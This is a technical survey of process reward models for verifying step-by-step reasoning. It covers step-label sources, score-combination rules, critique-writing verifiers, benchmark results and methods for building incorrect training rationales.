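*Step labels* give direct evidence of where the reasoning in a solution went wrong, which a single answer label for the whole solution does not. A *process reward model* is a verifier that scores steps. Given a question and a solution with *k* steps, it returns *k* scores between 0 and 1, each estimating how likely it is that the reasoning is still sound at that point.

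A step is usually a paragraph, because most software for preparing the data splits solutions at blank lines. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that this can split a long derivation or a piece of code partway through. The verifier reads the solution from start to finish, and a small classifier on top of the language model scores each step at its end. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as before, but sums it over steps instead of solutions.

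Annotators usually label steps only up to the first error, because later steps can be hard to classify. Suppose a solution wrongly finds that *x* = 5 and then doubles it to get 10. The doubling is correct arithmetic but gives a false result, so annotators could defend either label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling partial solutions instead of isolated steps. A partial solution is correct if it contains no error so far, so once an error appears, every continuation of it is incorrect too. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards the steps after the first error, while *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) marks them all incorrect. Under either convention, the annotator only has to find the first error.

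Targeting the first error is also practical, because people can check a claim about where it is but can't say whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and also shows how much good reasoning is discarded when solutions are labeled only by their final answers. Of 3,000 solutions with wrong answers, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct.

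Stopping at the first error works less well for long proofs, because that error may be a notation slip that any reader could fix, while the error that invalidates the proof comes later. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and record recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one.

The standard test of step verifiers is ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. The verifier must identify that step or report that there is no error. The score is called F1, but its formula differs from the usual one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes it as the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. If these are 60% and 90%,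 the F1 is 72%. A verifier that accepts every solution scores 0 because its accuracy on flawed solutions is 0.

### Combining the step scores

A developer needs one score for each solution to choose among several. Suppose tickets cost $12 each before a 25% discount, and Ana buys four with a $50 note. Her change is $14. The table shows two solutions with invented scores.

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
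|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four tickets cost 4 × 12 = 48. | 0.98 | The discount leaves 75% of the price. | 0.68 |
| 2 | 25% of 48 is 12. | 0.97 | One ticket costs 0.75 × 12 = 9. | 0.68 |
| 3 | The discounted price is 48 − 12 = 38. | 0.20 | Four tickets cost 4 × 9 = 36. | 0.68 |
| 4 | The change is 50 − 38 = 12. | 0.70 | The change is 50 − 36 = 14. | 0.68 |

Which solution wins depends on the rule for combining the scores:

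| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.68 | B |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.21 | B |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.68 | A |

The minimum step score best fits the definition of a valid rationale, because one bad step makes the rationale invalid. Zeng and colleagues also found that it worked better than the average or the last step's score. Averaging can give a high score to a rationale with three good steps and a false one. The last step's score is a reasonable choice only if it reflects earlier errors. In Solution A it doesn't, and the last step scores 0.70 despite the earlier error.

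Multiplying step scores penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.9 give a product of 0.35, while four steps at 0.8 give 0.41, so the shorter solution wins even though each of its steps scores lower. A solution can therefore gain by leaving out a step. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this by deleting a step from one solution, having a verifier score it again, and placing the edited version among 32 candidates. For all seven verifiers, on both easy and hard problems, the deletion changed the winner more often under the product than under the geometric mean (the *k*-th root of the product for *k* steps, which removes the length effect). The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, though it was two points or less for the one Qwen verifier.

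With that Qwen verifier, the two rules chose different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems, yet both got 447 answers right.

### Labels from people and from continuations

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is expensive to imitate, and Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 80% of it is accurate. Still, when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on it, the model's ProcessBench score rose from 74.3 to 83.0. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that human step labels matter a great deal on this benchmark, and that a verifier trained on automatic labels instead scored very low.

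The best-known substitute for human step labels comes from Math-Shepherd (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and doesn't require anyone to read the steps. A model continues a partial solution *K* times, and *c* of the continuations reach the right answer. The soft label for the last step of the partial solution is *c*/*K*. The hard label is 1 if *c* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

This procedure measures a step's utility rather than its correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides by 3 and then by 7, and treats the resulting 481 as prime. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40, not 3 + 481 = 484. If a model continued from the false step eight times, three of the continuations might still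 test 13, correct the mistake and answer 40.

| Step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Step is actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "481 is prime" | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | wrong |
| A sound step that the model can't build on | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | correct |

The hard labels are the reverse of the correct ones. A verifier trained on labels of this kind gave the claim about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100. In another problem, it gave a correct conversion of a base-3 number only 40.3.

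Xie and colleagues found that hard labels agreed with the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. Labels from a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had a lower F1 (0.55) than labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion (0.70). A stronger model can reach the right answer after more of the correct steps, but also after more of the wrong ones.

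Their remedy has two parts:

1. A language model reads each successful continuation and looks for a later passage that explicitly corrects the step under test. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the example, all three successes drop out and both labels for "481 is prime" become 0.
2. The verifier trains on the cleaned labels and then scores the training steps itself. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

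The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the first part alone and to 57.4 with both parts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 61.9 without special training.

The first part's large effect is a little surprising, since it raised the accuracy of the training labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The errors it removes may be the most harmful ones, because they teach the verifier to approve false statements. The second part is harder to justify. Xie and colleagues assume that few errors remain after cleaning, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label, but by their own count about 30% of the labels were still wrong. Although the method works on the benchmark, it could also entrench mistakes that the verifier makes with confidence.

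### Learning step scores from whole-solution labels

Jia and colleagues train the verifier without using continuations. Their method relies on the rule that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. The verifier estimates the probability *p*<sub>t</sub> that each partial solution contains an error. A formula combines these probabilities into one estimate for the whole solution, which they compare with the solution's label during training.

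Taking the maximum of the *p*<sub>t</sub> looks like the obvious formula, but it failed. The last partial solution is the whole solution, so the verifier could reach a low loss by judging only that one and giving all the earlier ones a meaningless constant. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted sum,

*p̂* = Σ *w*<sub>t</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub>, with *w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*p*<sub>t</sub>/*α*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*p*<sub>j</sub>/*α*).

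The formula gives more weight to partial solutions that look wrong, but it gives every one some weight. For a four-step solution with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.50. The formula gives 0.65 when *α* = 1 and 0.89 when *α* = 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.9. Lowering *α* follows the rule more strictly but spreads the training signal over fewer steps.

To test the method, the team took Math-Shepherd's solutions, discarded the step labels, and kept only whether each final answer was right. On ProcessBench the resulting verifier scored 40.2. One built on the same Qwen model with Math-Shepherd's step labels scored 27.8, and the best of the other methods scored 38.1. So the continuation labels had been worse than no step labels at all, at least for finding errors. (The team did choose *α* by trying 20 values on one of the benchmark's four parts, which flatters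 the result slightly.)

If a solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, its answer label trains the verifier to treat every step as sound. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails in this case. In another experiment, they took PRM800K and marked a solution as wrong whenever people had found a bad step in it, so that the whole-solution labels described the reasoning. With *α* = 0.2, a verifier trained on these labels performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. If this result holds elsewhere, developers may only need people to judge whether the reasoning as a whole is sound, instead of marking every step.

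### Labels from strong models and from a proof checker

The third common source of step labels is a stronger language model that reads the solution and identifies the first bad step. Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and gave it the right answer and definitions of what counts as a bad step. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of its verdicts on 30 solutions it had passed and 70% on 60 it had faulted. When they removed the definitions and the right answer from the prompt, agreement on the solutions it had originally passed fell to 7%, which suggests that the model now marked almost every solution as faulty.

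Newer models are much better at finding errors in solutions. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, with a reference solution, on 200 items from the two easier parts of ProcessBench. The model located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. On the paper's own data, it found an error in 120 of 733 Llama solutions with right answers (16%) and 34 of 709 Qwen solutions (5%).

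A reference solution makes the job easier, and for new problems there may not be one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically:

1. A model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each sentence with a line of Lean code. It gets no feedback, so its mistakes are genuine ones.
2. Lean checks the lines in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
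3. A second model decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code. It gets one attempt to repair a fault in the code.

This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotators, but the labels on failures are not fully reliable. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 failing steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. Usually, the step's sentence was correct but its code was faulty, and the second model had mistaken the faulty code for a mathematical error.

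### Verifiers that write a critique

The verifiers described so far mostly turn a solution directly into numbers. A language model can also write out its objections before it decides. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, train a model to check a solution step by step in writing and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". Since a single critique can be mistaken, the model writes *K* of them and averages:

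*r*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*<sub>i</sub>),

where *x* is the problem, *y* the solution and *v*<sub>i</sub> the *i*-th critique. If three critiques lead to probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90, the score is 0.34. The experiments used 32 critiques per solution.

In one test problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The problem asks how much he saves. The solution charges $10 for the pair instead of $20, discounts that to $8, and concludes that he saves $42, when the correct answer is $34. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999, apparently because the arithmetic is correct apart from the missed "each". The verifier that wrote critiques recalculated the bundle at $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

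Using a critique-writing verifier to choose among a Gemini model's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. As in the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, this measures only whether the final answers were correct. The verifier had to be trained on critiques, which another model wrote. Zhang and colleagues first considered keeping every critique whose final Yes or No was right, but that left many poor ones, because a guess is right half the time. Showing the model that wrote the critiques a correct solution for comparison improved them.

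ThinkPRM, by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), is a verifier that reasons at length about each step before labelling it. Its training used about 1% of the labels in PRM800K.

### Checking the critique

A critique can reach the right verdict through invalid reasoning, just as a rationale can reach the right answer. If a proof fails at step 7 but the critique identifies a valid step 2 as the error, the verdict "invalid" is correct but the explanation is wrong. A reward for correct verdicts would still reinforce that critique.

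DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds a second verifier that reads the first verifier's critique and checks whether the faults it lists exist. The first verifier receives its full reward only if its verdict is right and those faults are real.

Kong and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, along with experts' analyses of them, and had a model compare each verifier's critique with the expert's analysis. The table shows the share of valid proofs that each verifier accepted and the share of invalid ones that it rejected.

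| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rested on incorrect or incomplete reasons. When sound reasons were required, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest harmonic mean of the two rates, at 65.1%. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained a faulty inference or an incomplete argument. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

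Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model. Rewarding correct verdicts raised its rejection rate for invalid proofs from 51.6% to 67.3%. Also rewarding sound critiques raised it to 72.1%, but the test set had only 94 proofs, so this second gain amounts to only a few proofs. With more expert annotations, additional valid proofs and a stricter way of combining critiques, the final system rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones.

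The stricter rule is to write eight critiques and accept a proof only if none of them rejects it. With averaging, if only one critique found a fault, the other seven would outvote it. But the stricter rule can also reject more valid proofs. If each critique independently rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, at least one of the eight will reject it 34% of the time. In this experiment the loss was only two points, presumably because the critiques tended to make the same mistakes.

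### Finding the first error today

ProcessBench is now nearly too easy to test strong models. Its solutions come from older models that did not reason at length, and *OPV* (2025) reports that most reasoning models detect whether a solution contains an error with an F1 above 90%. They still lose points when they have to identify the exact step. The newest full set of scores, from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, also covers two harder tests. Hard2Verify contains solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and IMO-GradingBench contains graded proofs. Both columns show *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on valid and invalid solutions. Guessing would score 50.

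| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| The same model, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

The small model trained on PRM800K scores about as well as the Claude models on ProcessBench, but not far above guessing on the graded proofs. Training on the Lean labels produces the opposite pattern, probably because they come from proofs and apply a stricter standard to steps that are true but poorly justified. Strictness may also explain why *GPRM* (2026) lists a ProcessBench score as high as 87.9 for o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that is far weaker than any of the commercial models in the table. Differences of a few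 points at this level probably reflect how a verifier treats borderline steps more than its ability.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) also requires a verdict on every step, not only the first bad one. The score for this version is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on bad and good steps. In tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Most of the steps that Opus flagged were wrong, but it missed more than a third of the bad ones. The strongest process reward models score only 35 to 60.

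Judges that miss different errors can do better as a group. *Reasoning Jury* ran three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had them debate their findings. The best single copy scored 69.3 and the group scored 82.3, at about a sixth of the cost of one pass by Opus 4.6. A majority vote did much worse because the copies seldom flagged exactly the same step. Pooling everything that any copy flagged gave most of the gain, so the debate itself matters less than having several independent readings.

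The same team applied a jury of four other models to 1,920 solutions that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for a 2026 US mathematics contest. The jury found at least a minor fault in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with right answers, or about a third. Nobody checked these findings by hand, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many rationales were invalid. The descriptions of the faults seem to contain real information. When Nemotron retried the flagged solutions, it got 71.2% right with only the locations of the alleged faults, and 76.2% with the descriptions and severity ratings as well.

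### Beyond mathematics

Nearly all of these verifiers were trained on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues tested how well such verifiers work in other subjects, using college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The researchers compared a baseline majority vote over the answers with a vote weighted by the verifiers' scores, in which an answer counted for more if its reasoning scored higher.

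| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted by Math-Shepherd | Weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | 64.13% | 67.20% |
| Physics | 58.53% | 61.87% | 61.47% |
| Law | 35.93% | 37.24% | 36.28% |
| History | 49.20% | 49.87% | 49.40% |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | 44.70% | 45.17% |

The mathematics verifiers help in physics, where solutions also involve calculation, and do almost nothing in history or philosophy.

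VersaPRM is a verifier meant to work beyond mathematics. Its developers took a verifier already trained on PRM800K and trained it further on about 84,000 solutions from 14 subjects, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B. In law, it improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Adding solutions with artificial errors made no significant difference. To test whether the verifier had only learned the question format, the developers trained one version on the mathematics portion of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The mixed sample gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better ones within it, so the variety of subjects seems to matter.

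These figures all count right answers, so they don't show whether VersaPRM can recognise a valid legal or historical argument. Its labels give some reason to doubt that it can, because the Llama labeller was given the right answer and its instructions listed contradicting that answer as a reason to mark a step bad. A verifier could score well by learning which legal conclusions tend to be right, without getting better at judging the reasons for them.

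## How incorrect rationales are made for training

A verifier needs negatives, or incorrect rationales, to learn from, whatever kind of label the developer chooses. A negative is *hard* when it closely resembles a correct rationale. Hard negatives matter because a verifier can reject a garbled solution without checking its reasoning. They are difficult to make because the developer wants errors that look natural and can be proven wrong, but the errors that are easiest to prove are often artificial.

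Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h, and the question asks for its average speed over the trip. A valid rationale has four steps:

1. The first leg takes 60 ÷ 30 = 2 hours.
2. The second leg takes 60 ÷ 60 = 1 hour.
3. The whole trip takes 2 + 1 = 3 hours.
4. The car covers 120 km, so its average speed is 120 ÷ 3 = 40 km/h.

The table shows what eight methods might produce for this question.

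| Method | Negative |
|---|---|
| Sample a model's own failure | "The trip takes 3 hours and the car covers 60 km, so its average speed is 20 km/h." |
| Have a model defend a given wrong answer, here 45 | "The car spends the same time at each speed, so its average speed is halfway between 30 and 60, which is 45 km/h." |
| Give the right answer a wrong explanation | "The first speed always counts double, so the average is (30 + 30 + 60) ÷ 3 = 40 km/h." |
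| Alter one step | Step 2 becomes "The second leg takes 60 ÷ 60 = 2 hours." Steps 3 and 4 stay the same. |
| Alter one step and recompute the rest | Step 2 changes in the same way, the trip then takes 2 + 2 = 4 hours, and the average speed is 120 ÷ 4 = 30 km/h. |
| Place a true step too early | Straight after step 1: "The whole trip takes 3 hours." |
| Apply the wrong principle but calculate correctly | "The average speed is (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45 km/h." |
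| Train a generator to fool the verifier | "Both legs are 60 km long, so the two speeds count equally and the average is 45 km/h." |

### Training on matched pairs

A *contrastive pair* consists of a correct and an incorrect rationale for the same question. Pairing removes some features that distinguish incorrect rationales from correct ones but aren't errors. For example, if most incorrect rationales in a dataset answer hard geometry questions and most correct ones answer easy arithmetic questions, a verifier can lower its loss by recognising geometry. This doesn't help it tell apart the two rationales in a pair, because they answer the same question. If they also share their first few steps, the verifier can't use the notation or quality of the opening to distinguish them either.

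A verifier can use any remaining difference between correct and incorrect rationales, including length, vocabulary and the final answer, to tell them apart without checking the reasoning. If people wrote the correct rationales and a model wrote the incorrect ones, the verifier only has to recognise whether a person or a model wrote each one.

Ordinary cross-entropy judges each member of a pair separately. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Let *r*<sub>+</sub> be the verifier's score for a correct step and *r*<sub>−</sub> its score for an incorrect step that follows the same question and the same earlier steps. The pairwise loss is

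*L*<sub>pair</sub> = −log *σ*(*r*<sub>+</sub> − *r*<sub>−</sub>), with *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

It falls as the correct step pulls further ahead. Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, use a margin loss, which has the same form as the contrastive term in Korman's inverse model:

*L*<sub>margin</sub> = max(0, *γ* − (*r*<sub>+</sub> − *r*<sub>−</sub>)).

With their setting of *γ* = 0.5, a pair stops affecting training once the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher than the incorrect one. The table compares the losses on three pairs of scores.

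| Correct step | Incorrect step | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Only the last pair is in the wrong order, yet cross-entropy penalises the first pair more. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this wastes effort, since a system that picks the best of several candidates needs only their order. They also worry that because a hard negative shares most of its content with the correct step, pushing its score towards 0 can lower the correct step's score too.

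Adding the same amount to both scores leaves either contrastive loss unchanged, so neither loss sets what score a valid step should get on its own. A developer who wants to accept or reject individual rationales still has to set a threshold using labelled examples.

Contrastive training also works outside mathematics. In *Enhancing Relation Extraction via Supervised Rationale Verification and Feedback*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2024) applied it to identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related, such as a person and the city where they were born. A biased rationale might infer a birthplace just because the sentence mentions a person and a city. The team collected biased and unbiased rationales and trained a "rationale supervisor" to tell them apart. When the supervisor flags a rationale as biased, the system chooses new worked examples for the prompt and the model tries again.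 This procedure extracted relations more accurately than earlier feedback methods, though that is better evidence that the answers improved than that the rationales did.

### Negatives written as whole rationales

A model's own failures are the most realistic negative examples, because the rationales that the verifier will later judge also come from models. In mathematics, a wrong final answer guarantees an error somewhere in the solution but does not show where. A verifier that can work out the correct answer, such as 40 km/h, can also reject a solution that ends in 20 km/h without reading its reasoning.

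Asking a model to defend a chosen wrong answer gives the same guarantee and works even for questions the model always gets right. But the model has to argue for something it would not otherwise have written, which can make the text sound strained.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used such rationales in *SCOTT*, though for a different purpose. They wanted a small model to learn from a large one and to base its answers on its stated reasons. The large model wrote its rationales by *contrastive decoding*, which favours words that become more probable when the prompt contains the right answer instead of a wrong one or none:

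log *p*(word | question, right answer) − log *p*(word | question, wrong or missing answer).

This steers the rationale away from remarks that would suit any answer. *SCOTT* also trained the small model on rationales that defended wrong answers, with those wrong answers as targets, to make its answers faithful to the rationale. The small model therefore learned to follow a false rationale to a false conclusion, whereas a verifier should reject the rationale.

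Wrong explanations of right answers remove the most obvious clue to which rationale in a pair is incorrect, because both reach the same final answer. Labeling rationales by their answers can't supply these negative examples, since it would mark them as correct. However, a model asked for a bad explanation of a right answer may give a good one, and checking the answer won't reveal the mislabeled example. Developers can instead take a failed solution and replace its answer with the right one, as Kawabata and Sugawara did for their low-quality training set. This makes a valid rationale unlikely, but the number calculated in the last step may not match the stated answer.

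### Altering one step

Changing one step in a good solution produces a closely matched pair and shows the verifier where the error is. In the simplest version, a strong language model rewrites the step. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) takes correct-answer solutions generated by the model being trained and has the strong model rewrite exactly one step in each, leaving the others unchanged. It then trains the first model to find the altered step and to choose the better of the two versions, which appear in random order.

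Automatic checks confirm that exactly one step changed and that a program can still parse the solution. They do not confirm that the new step is wrong, so a valid alternative step would pass. They also do not confirm that the original solution was valid, because the method selects solutions by their final answers. If the original contained a miracle step, both solutions in the pair are invalid.

Leaving the later steps unchanged creates another giveaway, because real mistakes usually carry forward into them. In the car example, the altered step 2 gives 2 hours, but step 3 still adds 1 hour. A verifier can find the error by looking for a number that the next step doesn't use.

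Zeng and colleagues also made artificial errors by rewriting steps, but training VersaPRM on them brought no significant benefit. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a correct solution and two error types drawn at random from five, and the model chose a step and rewrote it to contain one of the two. The five types were a contradiction of an earlier step, irrelevant information, a false fact, a false assumption about the question, and a misreading of the question. This produced 73,829 altered steps, compared with 47,163 bad steps that the same model had found in ordinary solutions. The experiment doesn't show why the altered steps didn't help more. They may have been too easy to spot or wrongly labelled, or the verifier may already have learned what it could from the ordinary errors.

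### Recomputing the steps that follow

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, obtained much stronger guarantees by working with formal logic:

1. A program builds a correct chain of inferences from rule templates, starting at the conclusion and working backwards. A symbolic prover confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.
2. The program alters one step with an error that fits the rule used there. For example, it treats "exactly one of these claims is true" as "these claims are both true or both false".
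3. The prover tests whether the altered conclusion nevertheless follows from the steps before it. If it does, the program discards the example.
4. The program recalculates every later step as if the altered conclusion were true.
5. A language model translates both chains into English, with the same background story and the same wording for each fact.

Changing only one step leaves it inconsistent with the steps that follow, which reveals the edit. Recalculating the later steps removes this inconsistency. The altered step and every step after it are labeled incorrect in the training data.

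The prover guarantees only that a step does not follow, not that it is false. This test does not work for some error types, because the altered step reaches a true conclusion improperly. For those, the program checks that the step breaks a rule about direction, order or circularity.

One such example concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. A rule in the story implies that two claims, that he makes animal-shaped pastries and that baking brings him joy, are either both true or both false. The correct chain first establishes that he makes the pastries, then infers that baking brings him joy. The altered chain omits the step about the pastries but still states that baking brings him joy. The chains are otherwise identical, and both reach the same true conclusion, that he never took over the family bakery. The altered chain therefore has a right answer and an invalid rationale whose faulty step is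 known. However, it has six steps instead of seven, so its length could reveal that it was altered.

Of the 20,000 training examples, 1,185 contain a "redundant step" that repeats an inference the chain has already made. This label doesn't fit the definition of a valid rationale, because repetition is poor style but doesn't make a rationale invalid. More than half of the examples involve one of three confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of". That proportion results from the templates and some rebalancing by Chi and Wang, and nobody knows whether language models make these mistakes as often.

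In tests on seven sets of logic and language questions, each of the resulting verifiers chose among eight solutions. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with a Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with a Qwen model. The best verifiers trained on other data reached 0.575 and 0.610.

Choosing the most common answer scored 0.540 with Qwen. For Llama, Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for this voting method, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would be higher than their verifier's score. At least one listed figure must be wrong, because voting scores 0.720 on temporal reasoning, although reportedly only 0.604 of the questions had any correct solution among the eight. It is therefore uncertain whether the verifier outperforms voting with Llama.

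### True steps that do not belong

A step can be true but wrong for its place in a solution. In their training method, PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from a solution and use it as a negative example at an earlier point. For instance, the final root of a quadratic equation might appear before the algebra that produces it. They began with about 26,000 pairs from steps that people had labelled in PRM800K, and adding the early steps raised the total to roughly 220,000 without new human labels.

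These negatives are relevant and fluent, and they may contain no factual errors. But Agrawal and colleagues don't describe checking whether the early step already follows from what comes before it. "The whole trip takes 3 hours" follows from step 1 and the question, once the reader divides 60 by 60. A strict marker would reject the step for leaving out that division, but a lenient one would accept it. Phrases such as "therefore the answer is" also tend to come near the end of a solution, so a verifier could learn to reject a rationale just because one appears in the middle.

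Training starts with the pairs that the verifier already separates most clearly and moves on to those it separates less clearly. It excludes pairs that the verifier ranks in the wrong order, because they made training unstable. This also removes the cases where the verifier's judgement most needs correcting, unless the label is wrong.

PRISM's main results come from PRMBench, a set of solutions with deliberately inserted errors. The starting point was a Qwen process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

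| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy, with early steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, without early steps | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, early steps, easiest pairs first) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The early steps helped little under cross-entropy, so the loss seems to matter as much as the negative examples. Agrawal and colleagues compared thresholds and found that PRISM offered a better trade-off than the original verifier, although a stricter threshold would also reduce the number of wrong steps accepted.

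The improvement disappears on ProcessBench, which uses errors that models actually made. By the last stage listed, F1 had risen from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and fallen from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. The verifier located more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. On one set of competition problems, it found the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%.

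Zi and colleagues make a different kind of true negative. In their system, a model writes each step as a structured calculation, and a symbolic checker confirms its arithmetic, data types and units. The checker would accept (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45 km/h because the calculation is correct. The verifier must detect that averaging the speeds is the wrong method.

To make 140,000 negatives, GPT-5.2 proposed changing correct steps by using either a different formula or a different variable with the same unit, such as final velocity instead of initial velocity. A solver then recalculated the result, so the new step was certain to pass the checker. The verifier can't detect these negatives by redoing the arithmetic.

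Whether the new step is wrong depends on GPT-5.2's judgement. In the paper's example, the question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The correct step calculates ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules, and the negative calculates the momentum, 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s. But momentum can also lead to the correct answer, because kinetic energy equals momentum squared divided by twice the mass, and 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The step is wrong only if the rationale presents the momentum as the energy. Momentum also has the wrong unit for energy, which a verifier could notice without knowing any physics. Swapping variables that have the same unit avoids this clue.

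Mistakes of this kind occur naturally. Zi and colleagues found that when a model wrote Python code for 100 long mathematics problems, the code ran with faulty logic but no error message 21% of the time.

On ProcessBench, PRISM's verifier scored an average F1 of 68.8 alone and 74.2 with the symbolic checker, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen verifier it started from. Training on the new negatives alone therefore produced a weaker verifier than ordinary training did, presumably because they contained no arithmetic errors. In a separate comparison, training on formula swaps gave an F1 of 71.2, variable swaps 70.9 and a mixture 75.4. The mixture's 75.4 differs from the 74.2 in the main results, so differences of about a point deserve little weight.

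### Generators trained to fool the verifier

A fixed set of negatives stops being useful once the verifier has learned to recognise it. One remedy is to train a second model to produce errors that the current verifier misses.

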